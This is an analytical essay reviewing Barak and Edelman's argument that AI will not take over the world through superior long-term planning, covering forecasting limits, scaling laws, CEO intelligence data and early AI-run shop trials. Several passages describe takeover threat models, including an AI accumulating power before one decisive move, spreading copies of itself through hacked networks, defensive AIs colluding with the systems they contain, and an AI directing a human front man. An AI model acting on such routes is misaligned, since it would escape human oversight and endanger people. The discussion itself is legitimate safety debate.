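# Barak and Edelman's argument that AI will not take over the world by superior long-term planning

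## The essay and its argument

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over...* is an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman on whether AI systems could overpower humanity. The full title ends with a reference to "3-dimensional chess", meaning strategies too intricate for humans to follow. The essay appeared on 22 November 2022 on Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science, and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running debate about the dangers of AI. Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence gives little advantage in planning years ahead, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans to work. They conclude that people with good AI tools could compete with an AI that has long-term plans of its own.

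The idea for the essay came from the organisers of the Future Fund AI worldview competition, in which a philanthropic fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. In a note to LessWrong readers, Barak and Edelman described the essay as somewhere between an ordinary collaboration and an adversarial one, and said its views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's. The difference shows in the discussion below the essay, where Edelman concedes more than Barak does.

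### Humans with tools, machines with plans

Barak and Edelman give three reasons why chess programs are more worrying than calculators, which have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades without causing alarm. A human partner does not improve the play of the best chess programs, and even their creators do not fully understand how they work. The third reason is that AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, learned by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for the results of its actions. It will sacrifice a queen for a win many moves later. The fear is that future systems will apply this ability to trade short-term losses for later gains in the real world, pursue long-term goals at odds with human interests, and grow powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. Barak and Edelman call this the loss-of-control scenario. They distinguish it from the misuse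 of AI by people, for instance to build weapons or spread misinformation.

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term AI, which performs bounded tasks with results that people can judge on their own merits, from long-term AI, which pursues strategies over years and among many other agents. They think the contest that matters is between long-term AI and humans equipped with short-term AI, because people will use every tool they have, including AI. Descriptions of an AI takeover usually assume that humans would be unaided.

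Much of the argument then depends on how far the world differs from a board game. According to a footnote in the essay, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing.

The essay defines an agent's goals by its behaviour alone. An agent has goal X if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve X, subject to other constraints or objectives. A goal is long-term if it requires planning on a scale comparable to taking over the world, which might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Examples include maximising a company's market value over the next decade or a country's GDP over a generation. Short-term goals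 include winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that carries a given load, writing software to a specification and picking stocks for next week's return. Short-term AI can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or executing trades.

A reader on Windows on Theory objected that science depends on long-term programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, while many companies plan only for the next quarter. The objection weakens Barak and Edelman's case for sorting whole professions by time horizon. It counts less against their underlying test, because mathematicians can check a finished proof but could not have checked in advance that Hamilton's programme would succeed.

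A commenter on LessWrong raised a harder case, a system that writes the plan most likely to maximise a company's long-term profit, carries out the first step, and repeats the process. Each task is short, but the simplest explanation of the system's history is that it was pursuing long-term profit. Edelman, posting as benedelman, acknowledged that this might be a middle ground between short-term and long-term AI, though it felt to him closer to the long-term kind.

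### Two hypotheses and six claims

According to Barak and Edelman, loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. Hypothesis 1 is that "there will exist a powerful AI that has long-term goals". Without it, no AI could have long-term goals that conflict with ours. Hypothesis 2 is stronger: "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." A company or country that restricted itself to short-term AI would then be at a severe disadvantage. This second hypothesis is necessary because a hostile AI would have to overpower humans who will by then have short-term AI to help them.

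Jonathan Uesato, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that long-term AI would have to dominate short-term AI to displace it. He thought an advantage equivalent to 50 per cent more computing power might be enough for almost everyone to adopt it, unless developers, regulators and the public agreed that it was more dangerous. He also thought that if the horizon AI can handle keeps lengthening, developers who build "short-term" systems up to the current limit would end up with long-term AI anyway.

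Barak and Edelman direct six claims against Hypothesis 2:

1. Information-processing skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Long-range strategy would then not be a domain in which long-term AI is much more powerful than its rivals.
2. Engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from long-term systems. This counts against the word "only", since people could have the abilities without the long-term goals.
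3. Scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to the data and computing power behind it, may limit what software improvements can achieve. A long-term AI could not then become dominant just by rewriting its own code.
4. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Direct training for long-term goals would be a poor route to power.
5. Some powerful systems will come from training on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. This is a second argument against "only".
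6. A long-term goal will emerge dependably from short-term training only if it has a causal or statistical connection to the training objective. The target here is the possibility that every powerful system acquires long-term goals regardless of how its developers trained it.

Barak and Edelman begin with large concessions. They assume that a single AI system will one day far outperform all of today's humans across many fields, and they expect AI to surpass people within decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery. They accept for the sake of argument that someone may build a successful long-term AI, and deny only that it would have a significant advantage over humans with short-term AI. They also worry about misuse, and point out that Joseph Stalin and Kim Jong-un have had control of nuclear weapons. They admit that training in short episodes could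 produce long-term goals by accident, though they think this is easier to avoid than the problem of aligning an AI built to pursue long-term goals.

Barak and Edelman consider their claims more likely true than false, but not certain. Paul Christiano, who had spent four years at OpenAI, researches alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that fit human interests. He found this standard too weak to be comforting. He agreed that AI would probably not take over the world, but put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent and considered it the largest single source of existential risk. Edelman accepted that the essay should lower some people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe but did not rule it out.

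### Extracting short-term modules

Christiano's main worry was that Hypothesis 2 could come true as a by-product of training, even if nobody wanted an AI that plans far ahead. He thought only one of the six claims, Claim 2, was relevant to that danger.

Barak and Edelman support Claim 2 first by noting that researchers have begun to identify useful representations inside neural networks, including AlphaZero. Some of AlphaZero's components inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess engine that does not use reinforcement learning, and Stockfish went on to beat programs of AlphaZero's type. Barak and Edelman also draw on a theme of theoretical computer science, that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates can learn it. A complex system might likewise be able to explain its reasoning to a much simpler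 checker.

Christiano replied that he knew of no compelling example of extraction, that it was unclear how to do it even in principle, and that the Stockfish case did not look like a success to him. The essay's definitions strengthen his point because they class winning at chess as a short-term goal. AlphaZero is therefore a short-term system, and Stockfish can at most illustrate how ideas pass from one short-term system to another.

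Edelman largely agreed, writing that extraction was more likely than not to be "extremely hard". Barak called the matter an open question and suggested that the real problem might instead be keeping long-term goals from developing by accident, since developers who train systems on short-term goals from the start have nothing to extract. This answer leaves most of the overall argument intact, but makes it depend on Claims 5 and 6 rather than Claim 2. The point about checking holds up better. Christiano also favoured relying heavily on work being easier to verify than to produce, although an explanation helps only if the system has a reason to give an honest one.

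### Scaling laws and self-improvement

In Claim 3, Barak and Edelman respond to an old worry known as the singularity, in which an AI improves its own code, becomes better at improving it, and continues without limit. They argue that performance depends on resources. If most progress comes from adding data and computing power, an AI would have to acquire more of both to become stronger.

Christiano also thought rapid improvement without limits was unrealistic, but he objected that the curves shift as research advances, so a given level of performance takes less computing power. Edelman cited published comparisons between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The choice of design had little effect on the exponent of the scaling law. If error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is computing power, a better design leaves *b* roughly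 unchanged and has the same effect as multiplying *C* by a constant. A rival could therefore, in theory, make up the difference by buying more hardware.

Christiano accepted this description but drew the opposite conclusion. He conservatively estimated that doubling research effort cuts the computing power needed by a factor of four. (For semiconductors, he estimated that it cuts the cost by a factor of about thirty.) If AI systems did the research themselves on fixed hardware, and nothing else held them back, doubling the accumulated research would let the same hardware support four times as much AI labour. The next doubling would require twice as much work as the last, so it would take half the time. Progress would keep accelerating until the returns to research fell off.

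The crux is how soon that would happen, and scaling laws do not settle it. According to another commenter, Uesato said in the thread that the laws provide almost no evidence that current systems are near the limit of what a given level of resources can achieve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone could likely raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) by about thirteen orders of magnitude. Better chips could add about six if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of computation. At Christiano's rate, thirteen orders of magnitude would take about twenty-two doublings of research effort. Self-improvement surely has a ceiling, as Barak and Edelman say, but it may be far too high to protect anyone.

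### Putting prevention first

Barak and Edelman's practical advice follows from their view that AI will not take over by superior long-term planning. They write that societies restrain bad actors by preventing harm with locks and secure computers, deterring it with punishment, and aligning people with shared values through upbringing. AI safety researchers have concentrated on alignment because they expect AI to be too powerful for prevention or deterrence. Barak and Edelman would put more effort into prevention, and into capable AI with short time horizons that could help to monitor other systems. Their leading example is formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. AI coding tools could make such software far more common, and it would stop human hackers as well as hostile AI. On this view, advances in AI capabilities can also improve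 safety.

Christiano thought Barak and Edelman greatly underestimated the difficulty. He argued that if AI outperforms people at short tasks, people will come to rely on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and the defending systems might join the ones they are supposed to contain. Edelman asked whether this assumed that the defending systems had long-term goals. Christiano said it did, because he was imagining a world in which all the most effective systems have such goals and can achieve them by acting together. His objection therefore assumes something close to Hypothesis 2. It also exposes a weakness in the advice, since AI-assisted prevention offers little protection if Barak and Edelman are wrong about that hypothesis.

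Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, raised a problem that would remain even if the defending AI systems had no goals beyond their tasks. People at cyberwar with a long-term AI would have to tell their own systems what to do, and Kosoy asked how anyone would define "to prevent from hacking". Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified, since security experts catalogue and score vulnerabilities and anyone can verify an exploit by running it. Kosoy conceded that hacking was a poor example but maintained her general point. She argued that fully specifying realistic software would take colossal effort, and that a proof about software doesn't protect against flaws in the hardware it runs on. She thought the problem was much worse outside computing, for example in biological security.

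Barak replied that his argument did not depend on formal verification. Attackers and defenders already race to find unknown vulnerabilities, attackers to exploit them and defenders to fix them. He argued that both sides will have AI tools, and that these need not tip the balance either way. Kosoy responded that she had meant the difficulty of specifying goals, not the balance between attack and defence. In Barak's example, the attacker's goal is easier to specify than the defender's, because a working exploit proves that a system has a vulnerability, but no equally simple test proves that none remain.

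Christiano was more willing to accept Barak's point about cybersecurity, which he considered an unusual field because defenders might win even against much more capable attackers, though they do not at present. He expected other targets to be harder to protect. He also questioned the case for shifting effort away from alignment, because cybersecurity already received 100 to 1,000 times as much spending, although he estimated the expected social harm from its failures at perhaps a tenth of that from alignment failures.

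## Weather and world events: does skill stop paying at long range?

Claim 1, the one behind the essay's title, is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Barak and Edelman base it on the limits of forecasting. Choosing an action for its distant effects requires predicting them, and in a complex situation those predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. A sophisticated model easily beats a crude one at short range, but its errors grow until it does no better than a simple rule, such as expecting average weather for the time of year.

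The essay includes a sketch, drawn without data, of how two quantities change as the forecast horizon grows. The first is how well anyone could predict an event, which declines. The second is the cognitive skill, computing power or data needed to come close to that limit, which rises at first because more distant events are harder to work out. But many real systems become unpredictable at some finite horizon, beyond which the best forecast comes from a simple rule that takes only modest ability to apply. Barak and Edelman loosely call these systems chaotic, meaning that they are so sensitive to starting conditions that small measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless.

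Barak and Edelman draw their evidence mainly from the weather. Technology has greatly improved forecasts, but accuracy still falls sharply at longer ranges, and heavy computer simulation of the atmosphere is useful mainly for forecasts days to weeks ahead. They think macroeconomic forecasting follows a similar pattern. They also quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, where rules of thumb work, and "cloud-like" questions, where even elaborate statistical models fail, because effort helps most in the "Goldilocks zone" between them.

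### What better measurement buys

An invented example shows how little a forecaster may gain from better data. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches *E*. A starting error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days, so the forecast lasts 2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, and adding another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement.

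Many meteorologists have been more pessimistic than this. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea of a two-week limit to 1966, when Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Edward Lorenz, who proposed the "butterfly effect", argued in 1969 that errors at small scales, however minute, grow so fast that no improvement in measurement could extend forecasts much further. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the starting error tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

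Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast and compared it with the actual weather, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather analysis, and they cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a subset of 61 forecasts optimised over 32 days, some skill lasted for 33 days. The method depends on hindsight, since it uses the later weather to find the starting conditions. It also partly fits the quirks of one model. When they gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast that day.

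Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), casts more doubt on the result. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Error over ten days fell by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting conditions for the same dates. A close fit therefore does not show that the starting conditions had become more accurate. They now consider their earlier reading of the 30-day result uncertain because the method may have overfitted, meaning that it learned one particular outcome and nothing more general.

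Claim 1 holds for weather either way, because the error doubled about every six days even in the optimised forecasts, and nobody knows how to find such starting conditions in advance. But if the limit is a month, meteorologists will have been wrong by a factor of two about one of the most closely studied chaotic systems. That possibility is a reason for caution in estimating the limit in politics or business.

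### Weather settles, economies grow

In the discussion below Barak and Edelman's essay, Kosoy objected that they had misapplied chaos theory. The theory's central results concern systems confined to a bounded range of states. Many such systems settle into a fixed distribution, in which the chance of finding the system in each state no longer depends on where it started. For weather, that distribution is the climate. Kosoy pointed out that wealth and technology have no comparable bound on the scales that matter here. Physics must limit both eventually, but humanity is far from those limits, which leaves an AI ample room to plan better than people do.

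Compound growth illustrates her point. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 1.81 times its original size after 30 years. At 3 per cent it is 2.43 times its original size, about a third larger than at 2 per cent. Small differences in growth rates matter more with every decade, unlike small differences in today's weather, which don't help forecast a particular day next year. A planner who could raise the growth rate by one percentage point would get this benefit without having to forecast any particular recession.

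Barak replied that one can separate such a system into a predictable trend and a chaotic remainder. A relatively simple rule captures the trend, and over the long run the remainder is just noise, so extra sophistication adds little. He added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, citing theorems from the analysis of Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer.

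How far those theorems support him depends on the kind of complexity. Suppose a forecaster records 21 independent facts, each equally likely to be a yes or a no, and gets each one wrong 5 per cent of the time. A rule that relies on a single fact is right 95 per cent of the time. A rule that asks whether the number of yeses is odd is right only about 55 per cent of the time, because each mistake reverses the answer. A majority vote among the same 21 facts is right more than 85 per cent of the time. Noise therefore does much less damage to rules that pool a lot of evidence than to rules that any single mistake can reverse, and an AI could pool evidence on a far larger scale than a person.

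Kosoy was suspicious of Barak's claim unless he could make it more rigorous. She argued that processes run on many timescales at once and that the faster ones steer the slower ones. A planner can start from the slowest process it cares about and work back to what it should do now. For example, a government that wants a leading chip industry in 30 years can decide how many engineers and power stations it will need in 15, and then what to fund this year.

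Barak is right that an elaborate plan is unlikely to go as expected. If each of 20 steps has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the whole sequence has a 12 per cent chance. Kosoy is right that this does not prevent long-term influence, because a planner can revise the steps and keep the aim. Barak's reply also does not distinguish between predicting a trend and changing it. Predicting that an economy will keep growing at 2 per cent takes little skill, but working out how to make it grow at 3 per cent may take a lot. Neither Barak nor Kosoy showed how much superhuman skill would help with changing a trend.

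### Where extra skill pays most

Another commenter accepted that predictability declines with the horizon, but disagreed with Barak and Edelman about what peaks at middle horizons. The commenter thought that the skill needed to forecast as well as possible usually keeps rising as the horizon lengthens, because even very chaotic systems tend to contain some hidden structure, and building good rules of thumb is a skill that improves with intelligence. In this view, the marginal benefit, or the improvement a forecaster gets from a given amount of extra skill, peaks at middle horizons.

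In an invented example, the simple rule scores 0 and certainty scores 100. For tomorrow's weather, a strong forecaster might score 94 and an ordinary one 92. At ten days, they might score 40 and 15. At six months, if the best possible forecast scores 3, the strong forecaster cannot lead by more than 3 points.

The commenter accepts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that returns diminish at long range, but not their assumption that modest ability is enough to reach the limit. A small advantage can therefore remain, and how much it matters depends on the stakes. This view also implies that employers have most reason to seek intelligence for jobs with mid-range horizons, which could explain why chief executives score lower than doctors on cognitive tests, even if intelligence is useful to both.

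### AI and expert forecasters

On political and economic questions, AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, at least at short range. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench (2025) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. Half of the overall score comes from questions about published data, such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events. The basic measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

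The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best AI model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Tests of equal accuracy gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.41, so the institute could not reject equality, but this does not show that the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters.

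The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to account for these differences. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and without working in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

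A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That lead could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

Market prices have proved harder to beat. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none had outperformed the market price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. Only a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast came close. This result would be expected if prices already reflect most of what anyone can know.

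All of this is weak evidence on Claim 1, which concerns much longer horizons. ForecastBench collects predictions of data series at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range. Three-year forecasts from mid-2024 will resolve in 2027, and ten-year forecasts in 2034.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) breaks down accuracy by the time remaining before an event. Some AI models beat the market at the longer horizons in the study, while the market was more accurate in the final hours. The market's late advantage came from traders responding to news faster than the models did, so this pattern is weaker evidence against Claim 1 than it first appears.

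The closest thing to a multi-year test involves only human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on existential risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had been resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed equally well overall. Specialist knowledge gave no clear advantage over general forecasting skill at a range of up to three years, which mildly supports Claim 1. But both groups were highly skilled, so the result does not show that skill in general had stopped helping.

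Records of human forecasts don't show a clear cut-off either. niplav analysed predictions on Metaculus and PredictionBook and found that forecasts on the same question generally become more accurate as the answer approaches. But the same Metaculus data gave a horizon of about four years when fitted with one type of curve and more than 10²⁰ years with another.

AI and experts would forecast equally well if both had reached a ceiling on predictability, but also if AI were passing human level while still improving. The gap on Metaculus closed so quickly that it is too early to assume a ceiling.

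### From forecasting to winning

A more intelligent competitor might still win even if nobody can see far ahead. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that a competitor often needs to be only one step ahead of its rival to win everything. An army that can forecast the weather one day further than its enemy can choose a better moment to attack, and a trader with slightly better price forecasts can bet heavily on them. Small advantages also compound. A fund that never forecast more than a day ahead, but earned 0.1 per cent more than its rivals every trading day, would have about twelve times their money after ten years, provided its own trades did not erode the advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays company founders' claims that AI forecasts already produce large trading profits, but this evidence is anecdotal.

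Under the essay's definitions, picking stocks for next week is a short-term task, so people could use the same kind of AI to make the same trades. The objection succeeds only if the long-term AI has better short-range tools than everyone else, or uses them more effectively.

A different commenter argued that unpredictability might push an AI towards gathering power. An AI that cannot tell which takeover plan would work can still accumulate money and influence, which help with almost any long-term goal. Because they are so widely useful, seeking them need not alarm anyone. Once the AI had enough of both, it might be able to overpower humanity in one decisive move, perhaps even if it were worse than humans at long-term planning. Another commenter expected such an AI to rely on short plans that suit its strengths, such as using superior engineering skill to break into computer networks and spread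 copies of itself.

Edelman asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed at gathering power than ambitious humans with short-term AI. The commenter agreed that people could plausibly take over the world with such AI, but called that misuse. Edelman answered that the same safeguards, including coordination and mutually assured destruction, might then work against both the humans and the AI, as long as the AI was not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries.

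His reply is reasonable, but he concedes that an unpredictable world does not by itself prevent a takeover. In his view, people would be safe because rivals of similar strength could hold an AI in check. Kosoy gave a reason to doubt that the rivals would stay similar in strength. People communicate slowly and have limited trust in one another, whereas AI systems might share information much faster and verify each other's trustworthiness. They could then work together on a larger scale than any human organisation, an advantage that does not depend on forecasting.

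## The chief executive: would an AI outperform a human with AI advisers?

Barak and Edelman apply their argument to two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. They expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and they doubt the all-AI company would have much advantage.

### Advice that people can check

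In the adviser model, AI systems simulate the effects of decisions and suggest options, but a person decides. The adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve a measure that people understand, such as revenue. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

In the chief executive model, the AI chooses a strategy that does not advance by measurable steps and has no short justification. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program sacrificing its queen, when the only explanation may be a vast tree of moves and countermoves. The company would have to trust the AI blindly and would benefit only if it kept following the strategy. In the discussion below the essay, Barak suggested counting a strategy as purely long-term if no combination of gains on short-term measures can explain it.

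Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind would work in business, where events are much less predictable than in chess. They also doubt that a shrewd board would accept one. They consider whether an AI might use superhuman intuition to make excellent decisions that it could not explain, but find no support for this in the successes of deep learning. They think a great executive's intuition is often about which measures matter most, such as user experience or short-term profit.

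These two models leave out a large middle ground. An AI could run a company through ordinary decisions, each with a clear rationale, and make them better or faster than a person would. The essay also holds the AI to a higher standard than human executives meet. Boards already rely on judgement they cannot check because, as the essay itself states, nobody can confidently assess a leader's strategy until the company has carried it out.

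### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their view of leadership with data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), who linked Swedish army tests to later careers. About 90 per cent of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 enlisted, mostly at 18, and took a written test of reasoning. Psychologists then interviewed the men who scored at least 5 out of 9 and rated their leadership potential.

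| Group | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Male population | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| University economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |

On the cognitive test, chief executives of large firms averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. (A person one standard deviation above the mean outscores about 84 per cent of people.) But the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with mid-range horizons, such as medicine, demand more cognitive skill than jobs with long ones. They expect AI's main advantage to be fast information processing, which such tests roughly measure in people. If that skill were the key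 to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies are overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much companies pay their chief executives.

The army's scale could not have shown an average that high. Its top score of 9 covers the highest 4 per cent, so even a group of only top scorers would average about two standard deviations above the mean. The executives fall well short of that too. But the essay's table also omits the leadership scores, on which executives of large firms beat doctors. Those scores reflect traits such as initiative, perseverance and tolerance of stress. One commenter objected that Barak and Edelman give no reason why AI's advantage should be limited to the abilities that IQ tests measure.

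Christiano considered this the weakest part of Barak and Edelman's essay. He pointed out that competent executives are quite clever, though not at the extreme. Cognitive ability takes many forms that are only modestly correlated, experience matters a lot, and companies do not always choose the best candidate. He thought executives' high pay and above-average intelligence were, if anything, evidence that their cognitive ability has a large effect on their firms.

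Another commenter explained how selection could produce these scores even if intelligence always helped. If success also depends on charisma, luck and emotional intelligence, the most successful people will rarely be the most intelligent, because few people are exceptional in every respect.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that success and test scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of only 0.25. The most successful 0.1 per cent of people would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in success. Their test scores would average 0.25 × 3.37, or about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, which is almost exactly the Swedish figure. Yet a person who scored two standard deviations above the mean would be about five times as likely as an average scorer to be in that group. The Swedish averages are therefore compatible with a real benefit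 from intelligence.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* provides more direct evidence from about 26,000 Swedish chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 per cent for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. Among executives, each step up in cognitive score was associated with a similar percentage rise in pay, even within the top 4 per cent, which is evidence against diminishing returns to cognitive ability within the human range.

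The same study also gives Barak and Edelman some support. The three traits explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the size of executives' firms and 9 per cent in their pay. More than 100 times as many men in lower management jobs had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Intelligence seems to help steadily, but other things matter much more to who reaches the top.

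Edelman agreed with Christiano that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He said that good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning was very hard to find, and that this was a major reason he was uncertain about the whole thesis. He added that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI might fully substitute for the extra intelligence.

### Far beyond the human range

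The Swedish data cover only human abilities. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that people may differ so little, compared with what is possible, that luck outweighs those differences. A far more capable system could still have a clear advantage. Barak could not rule out that an IQ of 1,000 would make a difference in running a company, even if 140 is little better than 120. He did not expect such a jump, because of an idea from computer science called universality.

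Barak and Edelman see no reason to assume a second leap in intelligence that would put AI as far above humans as humans are above other animals. They draw an analogy with computing. Simple devices can run only some programs, but past a certain threshold a design becomes universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can perform any computation that any other computer can. After that, the resources of the whole system limit it, rather than the sophistication of each part. Barak and Edelman think that humans have passed a similar threshold and have since combined their abilities through language, printing and the internet. Economic output has grown about 10,000-fold, although human brains are much the same as they were in hunter-gatherers. In their view, Newton's crucial advantage over Archimedes was that he had more earlier work to build on.

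Kosoy replied that two universal computers can differ enormously in efficiency. If one is a million times slower than the other, a calculation that takes the faster machine an hour would take the slower one 114 years. Likewise, two learning methods can eventually reach the same conclusions even though one needs far less data. She saw no reason to think that evolution had brought human brains close to the limit, since evolution never produced a nuclear reactor or even a wheel. Another commenter noted that history shows what people achieve with better tools but the same intelligence, so it is not evidence of what greater intelligence would add.

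Barak answered that the comparison should be between whole systems, since people would have short-term AI to help with any task that demands speed or memory. Kosoy accepted that universality would matter if a human with short-term AI amounted to a scaled-up human, but she doubted that any easily specified short-term AI would achieve this. Universality alone does not favour either side, because an AI chief executive could be equivalent to a human one in principle and still win by reaching good decisions sooner.

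### How much can a leader read?

One commenter raised a dilemma about how people and short-term AI would divide the work. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos could perhaps read 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, all summaries by other people. The commenter estimated that an AI could absorb about 30 million times as much, down to individual customers' clicks. It might notice buying habits that no summary mentions, or a chance for two divisions to cooperate that only someone familiar with both would see.

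A human chief executive could leave this analysis to short-term AI. The commenter argued that if the human still combined the results into a strategy, a leader who could take in far more information should do better. If the analysis effectively determined the strategy, the human would be unnecessary, and the company would have built a long-term AI out of short-term ones. In either case, AI-run companies could still outcompete human-run ones.

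In reply to a similar objection, Barak said that chief executives are usually not the cleverest people in their companies, but that does not make them appendages of their best engineers. His argument requires only that AI not dominate human executives as chess programs dominate human players, and he did not claim that a human would do the job better. He could imagine an AI ten times better than he was at proving theorems, but was not at all sure that one could be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president. He did not think information processing was the bottleneck in that job.

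A human leader would keep a real role if the remaining decisions were about goals, such as how much profit to give up for growth, which more data cannot settle. But AI would still make most decisions about how to reach those goals, and setting them helps only if the human can tell whether the AI is pursuing them. Barak's standard may also be too lenient. If Uesato is right that a modest advantage would lead almost everyone to adopt long-term AI, human executives could lose their jobs to systems that were only slightly better.

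### Whom people trust to lead

Another commenter thought that humans with AI advisers would beat an equally capable AI because people would find them less threatening, which matters when power depends on winning trust. Barak agreed, writing that voters choose presidents less for cognitive ability than for how well they seem to share the voters' interests. An AI would face prejudice even if its goals were perfectly aligned with human interests, and would have to be better than a human by a huge margin to win people over.

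Kosoy answered that an AI chief executive might well be better than a human with AI advisers by a huge margin. She added that the AI could pose as a human or direct a human front man, and she expected many people to volunteer for that job if it brought them money and status. Her reply counters Barak's point, because a company led by a trusted human may still be following an AI's strategy.

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence makes anyone much more persuasive, citing how hard it is to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. Commenters replied that a person is much better at getting the bone than another dog would be, since a person can distract the dog or offer it something else. Dogs also cannot follow sophisticated arguments, so they are a poor guide to how easily a more intelligent system could persuade people.

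### AI systems in charge of real and simulated businesses

Early trials put AI in charge of very small businesses. Willison's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, gave the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet a small shop in Anthropic's office and told it to make a profit. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but made no profit because its mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. A second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

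In another trial, one AI agent ran a kiosk at a newspaper's offices and a second acted as chief executive. According to the news site Futurism, the venture started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to Wall Street Journal reporters, who manipulated the system into giving away its entire stock.

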